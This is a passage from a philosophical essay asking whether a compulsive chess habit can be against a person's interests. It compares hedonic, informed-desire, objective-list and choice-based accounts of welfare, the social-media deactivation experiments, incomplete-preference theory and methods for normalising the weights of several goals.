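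When people look back on an episode, their overall rating is close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and its length hardly matters. In one experiment, volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more. In a repetition with 37 new participants, 65% chose the longer trial.

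The same pattern could keep a chess player at the board. The figures below are invented, and v leaves instant utility unchanged.

| Evening | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Total utility | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Friends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

He stays up playing chess until he wins, and he remembers winning. Each evening of chess leaves him 3 units worse off than an evening with friends, but he remembers the chess as much better. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this neglect of duration helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

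Experienced utility differs from the attraction that Heathwood counts because it depends on how the hours feel, not on how much they appeal beforehand. Longing for the next game therefore does not count in favour of chess. The measure is based on the agent's own experience, and it can show a gain or a loss whatever the agent chooses.

The main objection is that people care about more than how their lives feel. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and argued that we would not want to spend our lives in it. A hedonist can reply that people may refuse only because they dislike giving up the life they know. Kahneman and colleagues reply more modestly that they apply their measure only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience the relevant criterion, and they do not claim that pleasure and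 pain are all that matters. This limit makes their theory easier to accept, but it leaves us to decide whether chess is one of those cases. If the player were unhappily writing a great book on the endgame, many people would judge his evenings by more than how he felt.

Another difficulty is measurement. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find episodes whose measured utility covers everything relevant and does not depend on the episodes around them. For example, a late night of chess can spoil lunch with a friend the next day. Kahneman and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at the computer. They count such effects in the instant utility of the later episode, so the spoiled lunch gets a low score of its own. Judging a habit would then require measuring much more than the hours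 spent on it.

Asking the player to predict how he would feel without chess is unreliable. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. He may expect evenings without chess to be empty simply because he is thinking about chess.

### What a better-informed self would want

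Informed-desire theories still base welfare on what a person wants, but they correct the wants first. Brandt's test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), keeps only the desires that survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the facts. A compulsion might pass this test, because the player could think hard about every friendship he has neglected and still want the next game just as much.

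Peter Railton's version in *Facts and Values* (1986) handles this case better. It brings in a fully informed and clear-thinking counterpart of the person and asks what that counterpart would want the actual person to want. The counterpart might enjoy an hour of chess himself. But he knows that the actual player never stops after an hour, so he may prefer that the player not want chess at all. On this theory a goal can be against someone's interests even if no amount of information would make him drop it. (The counterpart could still want the player to sacrifice himself for other people, so Railton needs some answer to the scope problem too.)

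David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have the information this counterpart needs. To compare two lives fairly, he would have to know what each is like to live. But some lives, such as Sobel's example of life in an Amish community, would feel different to someone who remembered living many other ways. If the counterpart forgot the other lives before trying each one and then recovered all his memories at once, we would have little reason to trust his judgment afterwards. He might also see the actual person's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

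Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that full information would change who the person is, because what we can appreciate depends partly on our character. Someone who could appreciate every possible life would have a very different character from the chess player's, and it is unclear why that person's wants should determine what is good for the chess player.

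Defenders can reply by requiring less information. To compare chess with an evening among friends, the player needs to know what the two kinds of evening are like, and he has experienced both, so no transformation is necessary. This reply seems right for small choices, but it is less convincing for a choice between a whole life with chess and one without it. The reply also requires a way to tell which facts are relevant. If a fact is relevant because it bears on his welfare, we need an idea of welfare before we can correct his desires.

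### Goods on a list and preferences as evidence

According to what Derek Parfit called objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Chess is a form of play, and an evening with friends is a form of sociability, so the player gets something good either way. But practical reasonableness includes governing one's own choices intelligently, and a man who cannot stop playing has lost some of that. So by this list, five compulsive hours could be worse for him than five hours he chose freely, even if the games were identical. Finnis also denies that the basic goods share a common scale, so a list like his can be used to identify gains and losses but not to calculate a net value.

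Critics of list theories doubt that something could be good for a person who would never care about it, however well he understood it. Railton thought such a theory would make people's good alien to them. Feinberg had a similar reason for denying that moral reform must be in the interest of a prosperous scoundrel. List theorists can answer that many of the goods on their lists involve the person's attitudes. Nobody has a friendship without caring about the friend, and an activity someone hates is hardly play. This answer works less well for knowledge, which people can have without caring about it.

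In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues instead that preferences are evidence of welfare, and that satisfying them does not constitute it. They are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Overvold's father was not trying to benefit himself when he chose to die, so his choice is not evidence that the short life was better for him. The chess player's five hours are also poor evidence, because his judgment does not control them. What he says about his friends may be better evidence.

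One can object that evidence has to be evidence of something, so Hausman needs a theory of welfare after all. He replies that we already know a good deal about what benefits people without such a theory. We know that pain, loneliness and poor health are usually bad for a person, just as people could tell a fever from good health long before they knew what temperature was. This reply is persuasive where the rival theories agree, but we still have to choose a measure when theories based on pleasure, informed desire and a list of goods give different verdicts on the same case.

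### Why behaviour cannot make the choice

We cannot settle the matter by watching the player, however long we watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine might learn what people want by observing them, but the proof applies to any observer.

In their model, an agent has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and compulsions. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer p and R from it. The model even assumes that the observer knows π perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

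This is still not enough, because for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. An agent with that planner would play five hours of chess whether it loved chess, hated it or cared about nothing.

A second construction reverses the verdict. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

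(−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p perfectly maximises reward, −p perfectly minimises it. An agent that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, even though the first always gets the best outcome by its own reward function and the second always gets the worst.

On the five-hour day, the player spends two hours each on research and friendship and five on chess. If the observer assumes that he divides his time perfectly, extra time must be worth the same in every use, which is true only if chess has a weight of √10, or about 3.16. The table compares this day with a chess-free day of 4.5 hours each for research and friendship, under four explanations of the same behaviour.

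| Explanation of the behaviour | Day with five hours of chess | Day without chess | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He maximises a total with weights 2, 2 and 3.16 | 12.728 | 8.485 | +4.243 |
| He minimises the negative of that total | −12.728 | −8.485 | −4.243 |
| He values nothing and plays regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He has weights 2, 2 and 1 but cannot stop playing | 7.893 | 8.485 | −0.592 |

Further observation would not help. If we watched him on days with more hours or stronger opponents, we could extend each explanation to cover what he did, and we could do the same for his complete policy.

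Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific practice of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data does not favour the maximiser over the perfect minimiser. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both turns one explanation into its opposite and adds very little to the program. The explanation that he values nothing is also short, because it contains little beyond a description of the behaviour. The explanation most of us would accept may be longer than any of these, since it has to specify how strong the compulsion is and when it takes hold.

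That last point is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest. But the basic result, that any reward function fits any behaviour, doesn't depend on simplicity.

Looking inside an agent's head might show what it wants, but only if we can interpret what we find there. In an appendix, the authors imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. In this situation one reward function is the negative of the other, yet she does the same thing. Reading her brain's decision procedure might show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards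 or from Bob's behaviour, but we would first have to know which brain process was the estimate and what it was an estimate of.

In practice we would watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they note that we would be relying on assumptions about how people act on what they want, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions. There may still be a fact about what the chess player wants, but the proof shows that we cannot learn it from his behaviour alone. Even the right reward function would not give us a measure of welfare, because a person may aim at something other than his own good, as Overvold's father did.

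### What economists add to choices

Economists who want to learn about mistakes from choices have to add assumptions of this kind. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), defend doing so openly. Their approach is easiest to see with bets. Suppose that a fair coin has landed tails five times in a row, and a man prefers a ticket that pays $9 on heads to one that pays $10 on tails. Let q be the probability he gives to heads and U the value he places on money. His choice implies:

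q × U($9) > (1 − q) × U($10)

If he prefers more money to less, q must be above one half. He thinks heads is due, although earlier flips don't affect the next one, and this belief leads him to take the worse ticket.

The inference assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him whichever way the coin lands. Without this assumption, his choices could also be explained by his knowing the odds and enjoying money more after heads. That explanation is hard to believe, though, and if we grant the assumption, we can conclude from his choices and the known odds that he has made a mistake by his own standards.

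This works well for mistakes about the means to a goal. A player who stays up because he overestimates his chance of winning the next game might reveal his error in the same way, if he were willing to bet on it. But a compulsive player may know his chances exactly. To call his behavior a mistake, we would have to assume which of his conflicting wants represents his interests, and his bets give no basis for that assumption. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead base welfare comparisons on choices that do not contradict one another, but they too need grounds outside the choices for discarding any of them.

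### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments with social media show that the choice of measure can matter a lot in practice. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among the users who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly selected group $102 to deactivate, while the rest kept using Facebook.

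The users who left Facebook spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also reported higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is how much people typically differ from the average) on an index of several questions. By their own reports, they were slightly better off without Facebook, although the payments people demanded imply that a month of it was worth a substantial sum to them.

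Users may have overestimated how much Facebook did for them, since participants valued it less after a month away, at below $100 according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-NYU study finds emotional and social benefits of disengaging from Facebook* (2019). In an earlier version of their paper, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) judged that any such bias was probably minor compared with the large benefit users got from Facebook. In the published abstract, they instead suggest that the usual measures may overstate that benefit. But a lower valuation after a month away does not prove that the first one was mistaken, because the month could have broken a habit or changed what the users wanted.

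The payments may also reflect benefits that the well-being questions missed. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, for example, and someone might reasonably want to be informed even if the news makes him miserable. Each user also named a price for leaving while his friends stayed, and Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues have found that many students would pay for everyone to leave. Finally, the well-being result is an average. The people who gained most from leaving may have asked for very little money, so the trial does not show that the two measures disagreed about any particular person.

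Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) confirmed the direction of the effect in a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, and offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. Everyone reported, before and after, how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

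| Result | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value for this result alone | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Value after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Improvement as a share of an average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if leaving the platform had no effect. The researchers set a threshold of 0.05 in advance, so the Facebook result passes after the adjustment but the Instagram result does not. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional state. In an unplanned analysis, women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram, with an improvement of 0.111.

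People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The study therefore mainly compares these platforms with whatever else people do on their phones, and it provides little evidence about the effect of an evening offline. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and those who did had been willing to leave for $25 a week, so they may have valued the platforms less than most users do. The group that stayed away longer also received $125 more, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of leaving. The study did not compare users' valuations with their emotional state, so it strengthens the evidence about feelings but does not show again that the two measures conflict.

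### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

Users in the Facebook trials might have wanted to be happy but failed to foresee what would make them happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) removed that possibility in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* by asking people for their predictions. They described pairs of options to survey respondents and asked both which they would choose and which they thought would give them higher well-being. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves less time for sleep.

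The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, so in about one case in six people said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy. The match rate ranged from less than half in some versions of the survey to more than 95% in others. The mismatches also followed a pattern that random carelessness would not produce. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain what they said they would choose, even after the researchers took predicted well-being into account.

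The choices were hypothetical, and a respondent who picks the higher salary in a survey might not accept the job. The researchers measured expected well-being, which can differ from how people would actually feel. Most importantly, the surveys do not show that anyone would be making a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists have misread what people want. If welfare is experienced utility, someone who correctly expects to be less happy in the better-paid job is worse off for taking it. An objective list theorist may count purpose and control as benefits in their own right and reach the opposite conclusion. Hausman would first ask whether the person was choosing for his own benefit, since someone who takes the job to support his family may be knowingly giving something up for them.

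## Verdicts by agreement among goals and by weighted sum

When measures of welfare disagree about the chess player, one cautious response is to accept only the verdicts on which they all agree. We can treat his goals the same way. If an evening of chess leaves him worse off by every goal he has, we can conclude that he is worse off overall without weighting the goals. We don't need units either, because this test uses only the order in which each goal ranks the outcomes.

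### When every goal does worse

Suppose we leave out the tested goal and say that a goal is against an agent's interests when pursuing it makes every other goal do worse. In the nine-hour example, the best amount of chess takes half an hour each from research and friendship, which would otherwise get 4.5 hours each. By this definition, chess is against the agent's interests even at its best level, and so is any other goal that takes something from each of the rest.

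This version is also easy to evade. If the agent takes the whole hour from research, friendship keeps its 4.5 hours, so not every other goal does worse, even though the total falls slightly, from 9 to 8.984. We could relax the condition to require only that at least one other goal does worse and none does better. But then a small benefit to one other goal is enough to prevent a verdict. If the agent also wants to keep up its French and its chess opponent speaks French, the test gives no verdict, however much research and friendship lose. The more goals an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one of them benefits.

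If we include chess, the agent has made a mistake only if some other feasible day would have satisfied every goal better. Suppose it plays for two hours late at night, when it is too tired to enjoy the games, and gets a chess satisfaction of only 0.9. Research and friendship get 3.5 hours each, for a satisfaction of 1.87 each. On the best day all three satisfactions are higher, at 2 for research, 2 for friendship and 1 for chess, so the late games are a waste whatever weights we give the goals.

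But that comparison is with a better way of playing. Compared with a day without chess, the tired games still raise the satisfaction of the chess goal from 0 to 0.9. A day without chess gives that goal its lowest possible score, so such a day can never be better for every goal than a day with chess. Including the tested goal therefore lets us criticise how an agent pursues a goal, but hardly ever the goal itself. The exception is a goal that is less satisfied when the agent pursues it, as when someone tries so hard to fall asleep that he stays awake.

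### Preferences with gaps

Economists have studied this kind of agreement in the theory of incomplete preferences. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, conceded in 1944 that one may doubt whether people can always decide. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked out what remains of the theory without that assumption. One of their reasons was that a decision maker may consist of several agents with different objectives, as a coalition does.

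They keep two other axioms about preferences over lotteries. Independence means that if p is at least as good as q, this remains true when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. Continuity means that a preference that holds for every pair in a converging sequence also holds in the limit. If the possible outcomes form a compact space (any finite list does), a preference satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that:

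p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. If two functions in U rank a pair of lotteries in opposite ways, the agent neither prefers one lottery to the other nor is indifferent between them.

This can help with chess when the agent has only a rough idea of how much chess matters to it. The best day without chess has a total of 8.485. Suppose the agent is sure only that chess has a weight between 0.5 and 1, and let U contain the total for every weight in that interval. A day with 4 hours of chess and 2.5 hours each for research and friendship then has a total between 7.325 and 8.325. Its total is lower than that of the day without chess under every function in U, so the agent can conclude, without settling on an exact weight, that four hours are too many. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the highest total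 is 9.325 and there is no verdict.

The theorem does not specify which functions belong in U, however. If one of them measures only satisfaction of the chess goal, only waste can count as a loss compared with another day. If none of them includes chess, any sacrifice for it counts as a loss. If the agent cannot rank the four-hour day against the day without chess, deriving U from the agent's own preferences, as the theorem does, will leave the two days unranked as well.

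The set is also not unique. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preferences if they generate the same functions when we add up members with non-negative weights, add constants and take limits. For example, if U already contains separate functions for the satisfaction of research, friendship and chess, adding their weighted total to U doesn't change the preferences it represents, because the total must go up when all three do.

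Robert Aumann had earlier looked for a single function that gives the better option a higher value whenever the agent has a strict preference. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a function exists under their axioms, but nobody can recover the original preferences from it. Their proof scales the utilities and adds them with weights that halve at each step, only to keep an infinite sum finite, and many other positive weights would have worked as well. More generally, any weighted total with positive weights preserves every agreement among the goals, but it also ranks the options on which they disagree, and those rankings depend on the weights.

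### Choices that contradict one another

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, look for agreement among a person's choices instead of among goals or utilities. In their framework a choice situation consists of a set of options X and an ancillary condition d, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that an outside adviser would not treat as part of the options. Examples are the time of the choice, the order of the list and the default. Their rule is:

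x P* y if and only if y is never chosen when x is available

If the chess player never picks chess on an evening when he could see his friends, then under P* seeing his friends is better for him. The rule never ranks options in a circle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, he could choose none of them when all three were available, yet he must choose something. This assumes that the situations we count include one with all three options. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* makes more comparisons than any other rule that never overrules a choice, that is, never calls an option improvable when the person would choose it from the same set.

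It follows that whatever a person chooses in a situation we count is at least a weak optimum, meaning that no available alternative is better. So if we count an agent's four-hour day as a genuine choice, the agent cannot have acted against its interests. Overvold found this conclusion unacceptable in the case of the father.

The rule also gives no verdict when choices conflict. Suppose that at noon the player chooses to spend the evening with friends, but at eight o'clock, with the board in front of him, he chooses chess. Since he sometimes chooses each when the other is available, the rule ranks neither above the other. Even if he chose his friends on 364 evenings and chess on only one, with the same options each time, the rule would not rank his friends above chess. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* is the same as strict Pareto dominance among the "selves" that choose at different times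 or in different moods, provided that the same sets of options arise under every condition and he maximises some utility function in each. The evening self prefers chess, so chess cannot be dominated.

Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman take a related approach, closer to the idea of several goals. They explain inconsistent choices as compromises among conflicting preferences a person holds at the same time, and they judge welfare by what all those preferences have in common. Bernheim and Rangel object that this does not generally match standard welfare analysis even for someone whose choices are consistent. That may not be a fault for our question, because a man whose goals conflict can still divide his days consistently, and we want to know whether that division is bad for him.

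P* can rank more pairs only if we count fewer choices. If we discard the player's choice at eight o'clock, P* ranks friends above chess, and if we instead discard his noon plan, it ranks chess above friends. Bernheim and Rangel report that people defend both positions in such cases. Some trust the earlier choice because it is made too far ahead for lapses of self-control to affect it, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices cannot resolve the dispute.

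The player can't settle this by choosing which of his choices should count, because he has to make that further choice at some time and in some state of mind too. If he makes it at noon, he is as far from the board as he was when he made the choice it is supposed to vindicate. Asking him to choose between that choice and the evening one raises the same problem at the next level. Counting whichever choice he makes most often doesn't work well either, because the count depends on how we describe the situations, and he may think most clearly in a rare one.

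Bernheim and Rangel prefer to discard choices made by people who misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car coming from the right. Evidence about attention, memory or the brain can help identify such cases. In earlier work, they argued that after repeated drug use, cues associated with the drug disrupt the system that forecasts rewards, so choices made in the presence of those cues should not count.

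This is a judgement from outside the choices, but it is narrower than deciding what is good for the player. Anyone who disagrees can put the discarded choices back and see whether the verdict changes. Discarding a choice works if the player sits down for one game and forgets that he promised to meet a friend, but it works less well if he remembers the promise, knows how the evening will go and plays anyway. To discard his choice then, we would have to show that the sight of the board disrupts his forecasts as a drug cue might, and also decide that such a disruption disqualifies a choice.

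### How much chess has to count

A weighted sum always gives a verdict. Keep the weights of research and friendship at 2, and let the weight of chess be w. The total on the four-hour day is then:

2√2.5 + 2√2.5 + w√4 = 6.325 + 2w

The best day without chess totals 8.485. The break-even weight is the loss to the other goals divided by the satisfaction of the chess goal, or (8.485 − 6.325) / 2 = 1.08. The four-hour day is a loss if w is below 1.08 and a gain if w is above it.

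| Weight of chess | Four-hour day compared with no chess | Best number of hours of chess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.161 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.161 | 1.00 |
| 1.08 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | +0.839 | 1.98 |
| 2.53 | +2.899 | 4.00 |

At weights between 1.08 and 2.53, four hours are better than none but more than the best amount, so only the mild complaint applies. The break-even weight depends on how long the agent plays. It is 0.485 for one hour, 1.08 for four and 2.83 for all nine. It approaches zero as the playing time does, because the first few minutes bring a lot of satisfaction and set the other goals back very little. So some amount of chess is a gain at any positive weight, as we would expect from the all-goals inequality.

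The calculation does not determine w. We could infer it from the agent's behaviour, as we did for the five-hour day, by assuming that the player divided his time perfectly. On the four-hour day, that assumption requires w/4 to equal 1/√2.5, so w is 2.53. With that weight, the four-hour day is the best possible day and a large gain over no chess.

Weights inferred from a choice can never show that the same choice was a mistake, so we would have reached a favourable verdict from any other day too. With square-root satisfaction, a split that uses all nine hours is optimal when the weights are proportional to the square roots of the hours spent on each goal. If an agent had spent eight hours on chess and half an hour each on research and friendship, we would have inferred a chess weight of 8 and concluded that the agent had no reason for regret.

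We can avoid this circle by taking the weights from other choices. If the agent normally plays for one hour, its ordinary days imply a weight of 1, and with that weight today's four hours are a loss of 0.161. But then we have to treat the ordinary days as authoritative and today as an exception. Someone else could say that the agent finally had an opponent worth playing, and that today shows how much it cares about chess. This is the same disagreement as the one over noon and eight o'clock.

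### Putting goals on a common scale

We could try to compute the weights from the goals instead of inferring them from choices. Philosophers have developed methods for doing this while working on moral uncertainty, which is being unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to calculate each option's expected value by averaging its value across the theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. This requires a common scale, which the theories lack. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study ways to construct one from the statistics of each theory's scores. They tentatively suggest that the same methods might help with goods that have no common measure, such as people's welfare and the natural environment. Goals also have no common measure, so the methods might help with them too.

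The methods all have the same form:

weight of a goal = its share of influence ÷ the spread of its scores over the options

Range normalisation measures the spread as the gap between the best and worst scores. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, and economists know it as the zero-one rule. Variance normalisation uses the standard deviation of the scores. In both cases, changing a goal's units makes no difference, because the spread changes in the same proportion as the scores.

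The spread depends on which options we include. Suppose the agent considers four days, with 0, 1, 4 and 9 hours of chess and the remaining time split equally between research and friendship. The chess scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their range is 3. Suppose also that the shares of influence give research and friendship starting weights of 2 each and chess a starting weight of 1.2. The day with four hours of chess then scores 0.239 higher than the day with none.

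Now the agent receives an invitation to spend the whole day with a grandmaster, which would score 4.5 for chess and nothing for research or friendship. It would never accept, because the day totals only 5.4 by the original weights. But the invitation increases the range of the chess scores from 3 to 4.5, so range normalisation cuts the weight of chess from 1.2 to 0.8. The four-hour day is now worse than no chess by 0.561, although neither day has changed.

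Variance normalisation also reverses the verdict here, although the change is smaller. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of the three philosophers, points out a further weakness, which is that duplicate options affect the variance but not the range. Suppose that on the day without chess the agent can reach its office by three equally good routes, and it lists each as a separate option. In the table, the weight of chess is rescaled so that research and friendship stay at 2, and the net value compares the four-hour day with no chess.

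| Options on the list | Chess weight by range | Net value | Chess weight by variance | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four days | 1.20 | +0.239 | 1.20 | +0.239 |
| The four days and the grandmaster's invitation | 0.80 | −0.561 | 0.96 | −0.238 |
| The four days, with three routes to the office | 1.20 | +0.239 | 1.05 | −0.061 |

Another normalisation would not remove the problem entirely. According to the post, every method of this kind that respects Pareto dominance, and in which no single utility function determines the outcome, can change its verdict when someone adds or removes an irrelevant option.

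The post's author calls range normalisation the "dumbest" method but defends it because it has the best formal properties of those compared. It treats a goal and its exact opposite alike, and is unaffected by duplicates or by irrelevant details such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Such details do affect normalisation by variance. If an agent could respond differently to blue ink and black ink, the variance has to cover every combination of responses, and the differences partly average out.

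Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalisation because it gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two classes. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Range normalisation makes that lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so under it she should tell the truth. A goal can also sort outcomes into two classes. If a man's goal is never to miss a day of chess, each day scores either 0 or 1, and the full range is at stake every evening. His goal of being a good friend can be met to many degrees, and a single evening changes its score only a little.

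They prefer variance, and they offer two arguments based on what they call equal say, the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence, so we might measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If we treat the scores as coordinates of a point and use straight-line distance, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Using the largest single difference as the distance gives the range instead, and they admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct.

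Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides her credence among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this changes her choice between two options is proportional to the difference between their scores on that theory. When it does change her choice, the theory gains that same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging the squared differences over pairs of options gives the variance. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we get the average difference instead. *Moral Uncertainty*, a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, also argues for variance over Lockhart's rule in its chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*. Leicht (2023) also appeals to equal say but arrives at a different method, in which each theory's scores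 add up to the same total.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reply to the problem of the grandmaster's invitation. They distinguish narrow methods, which recalculate the weights for each decision, from broad ones, which fix them once for all the decisions an agent might face. They prove that narrow methods lead to cycles. For example, suppose three goals have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and there are three options, A, B and C. From best to worst, the 40% goal ranks them C, B, A, one 30% goal ranks them A, C, B, and the other ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, every narrow method gives the same result as a weighted vote, so B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

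A broad method would already have included the invitation, so its arrival would not change the weight of chess. Duplicates would also matter less, because three routes to the office would together get the probability that a single route would have had. But the method needs a probability for every option the agent might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before learning anything. They accept that people will often be unable to do the calculation, but reply that they are defining the right answer, not offering a practical procedure. Even so, two agents with identical goals and identical days could get opposite verdicts about chess because one started out thinking grandmasters' invitations more likely.

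A more basic difficulty is that normalisation puts goals in common units without determining how much each one matters. With moral theories, credences set each theory's share of influence, so someone who thinks a theory unlikely gives it little influence. Goals have no credences. If the agent gives all three of its goals equal shares and considers every way to divide the nine hours, each goal ranges from 0 to 3, all the weights are equal, and the best day has three hours of each. The agent then can't express that it cares less about chess. If the shares are unequal, they express how much each goal matters, which is what we were trying to find out.

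It is also unclear why goals should have equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that people can suffer unfairness but theories cannot, and goals cannot either. They disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything about how theories really compare by giving them equal say. They are more confident that equal say helps when there is no fact of the matter or when we want to limit the influence of extreme views. Someone who asks whether chess is bad for him wants to know about his own good, and a fair compromise among his goals may not answer that.

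A comment under the post suggests equalising the value of one extra dollar across theories instead. With time in place of money, one extra hour would be worth the same for every goal. If we apply this to the agent's actual day, with four hours of chess, the weight of chess is 2.53. This is the weight we inferred from the agent's choice, so the reasoning is circular again.

### Deciding the weights

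Some people think it is a mistake to look for a formula. On their view, an agent that cares about research, friendship and chess has to decide how much each counts, and no law of rationality determines this. The methods above give this view some support, because each defence of a normalisation depends on a choice of distance, of options or of what counts as influence. An agent that makes those choices has largely decided the weights indirectly, so it may as well decide them openly.

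One can reply that people often do not know what matters to them and are trying to find out. Telling a man who wonders whether he plays too much chess that it is up to him does not help him. He might learn something by imagining his goals negotiating with one another, or by calculating what giving them equal say would imply and noticing whether the result appals him. These methods can inform his decision even if he is not bound by their results.

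A decision about weights can also provide a standard only if the agent makes it before the verdict. An agent that may pick any weight after a day of chess can make the day a gain by picking 1.1 or a loss by picking 1. If it settles on a weight of 1 in advance, four hours of chess are a loss even if it later plays them willingly. This verdict is neither circular nor empty, since the standard does not come from the choice to play and the result could have been a gain. But the weight can still reflect the goal being tested. A man who sets his weights while longing for the next game may give chess a weight of 3, and by that standard four hours are a gain.

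## Measuring what one goal costs the others

An agent that cannot decide in advance how to weight its goals might instead measure how much chess interferes with research and friendship, hoping that a high enough score would show that chess is bad for it. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have devised many such scores. Most describe conflict between players in a game, so applying them here requires treating each goal as a player.

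### The loss to the other goals

The simplest score is the loss to the other goals, O(b) − O(a), which is the payment in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism described earlier. Economists often call it the Clarke payment, after Edward Clarke. It is never negative. The score is 0.485 for chess and 1.708 for research, so the more important goal gets the worse score.

We can correct for importance by dividing the loss to the other goals by what the tested goal itself contributes. Chess contributes 1 on the best day and research contributes 4, so the ratios are 0.485 for chess and 1.708/4 = 0.427 for research. Chess now has the slightly higher ratio, which is closer to what someone who complains about chess has in mind. But on a perfectly planned day the ratio cannot exceed 1, because the other goals never lose more than the tested goal gains.

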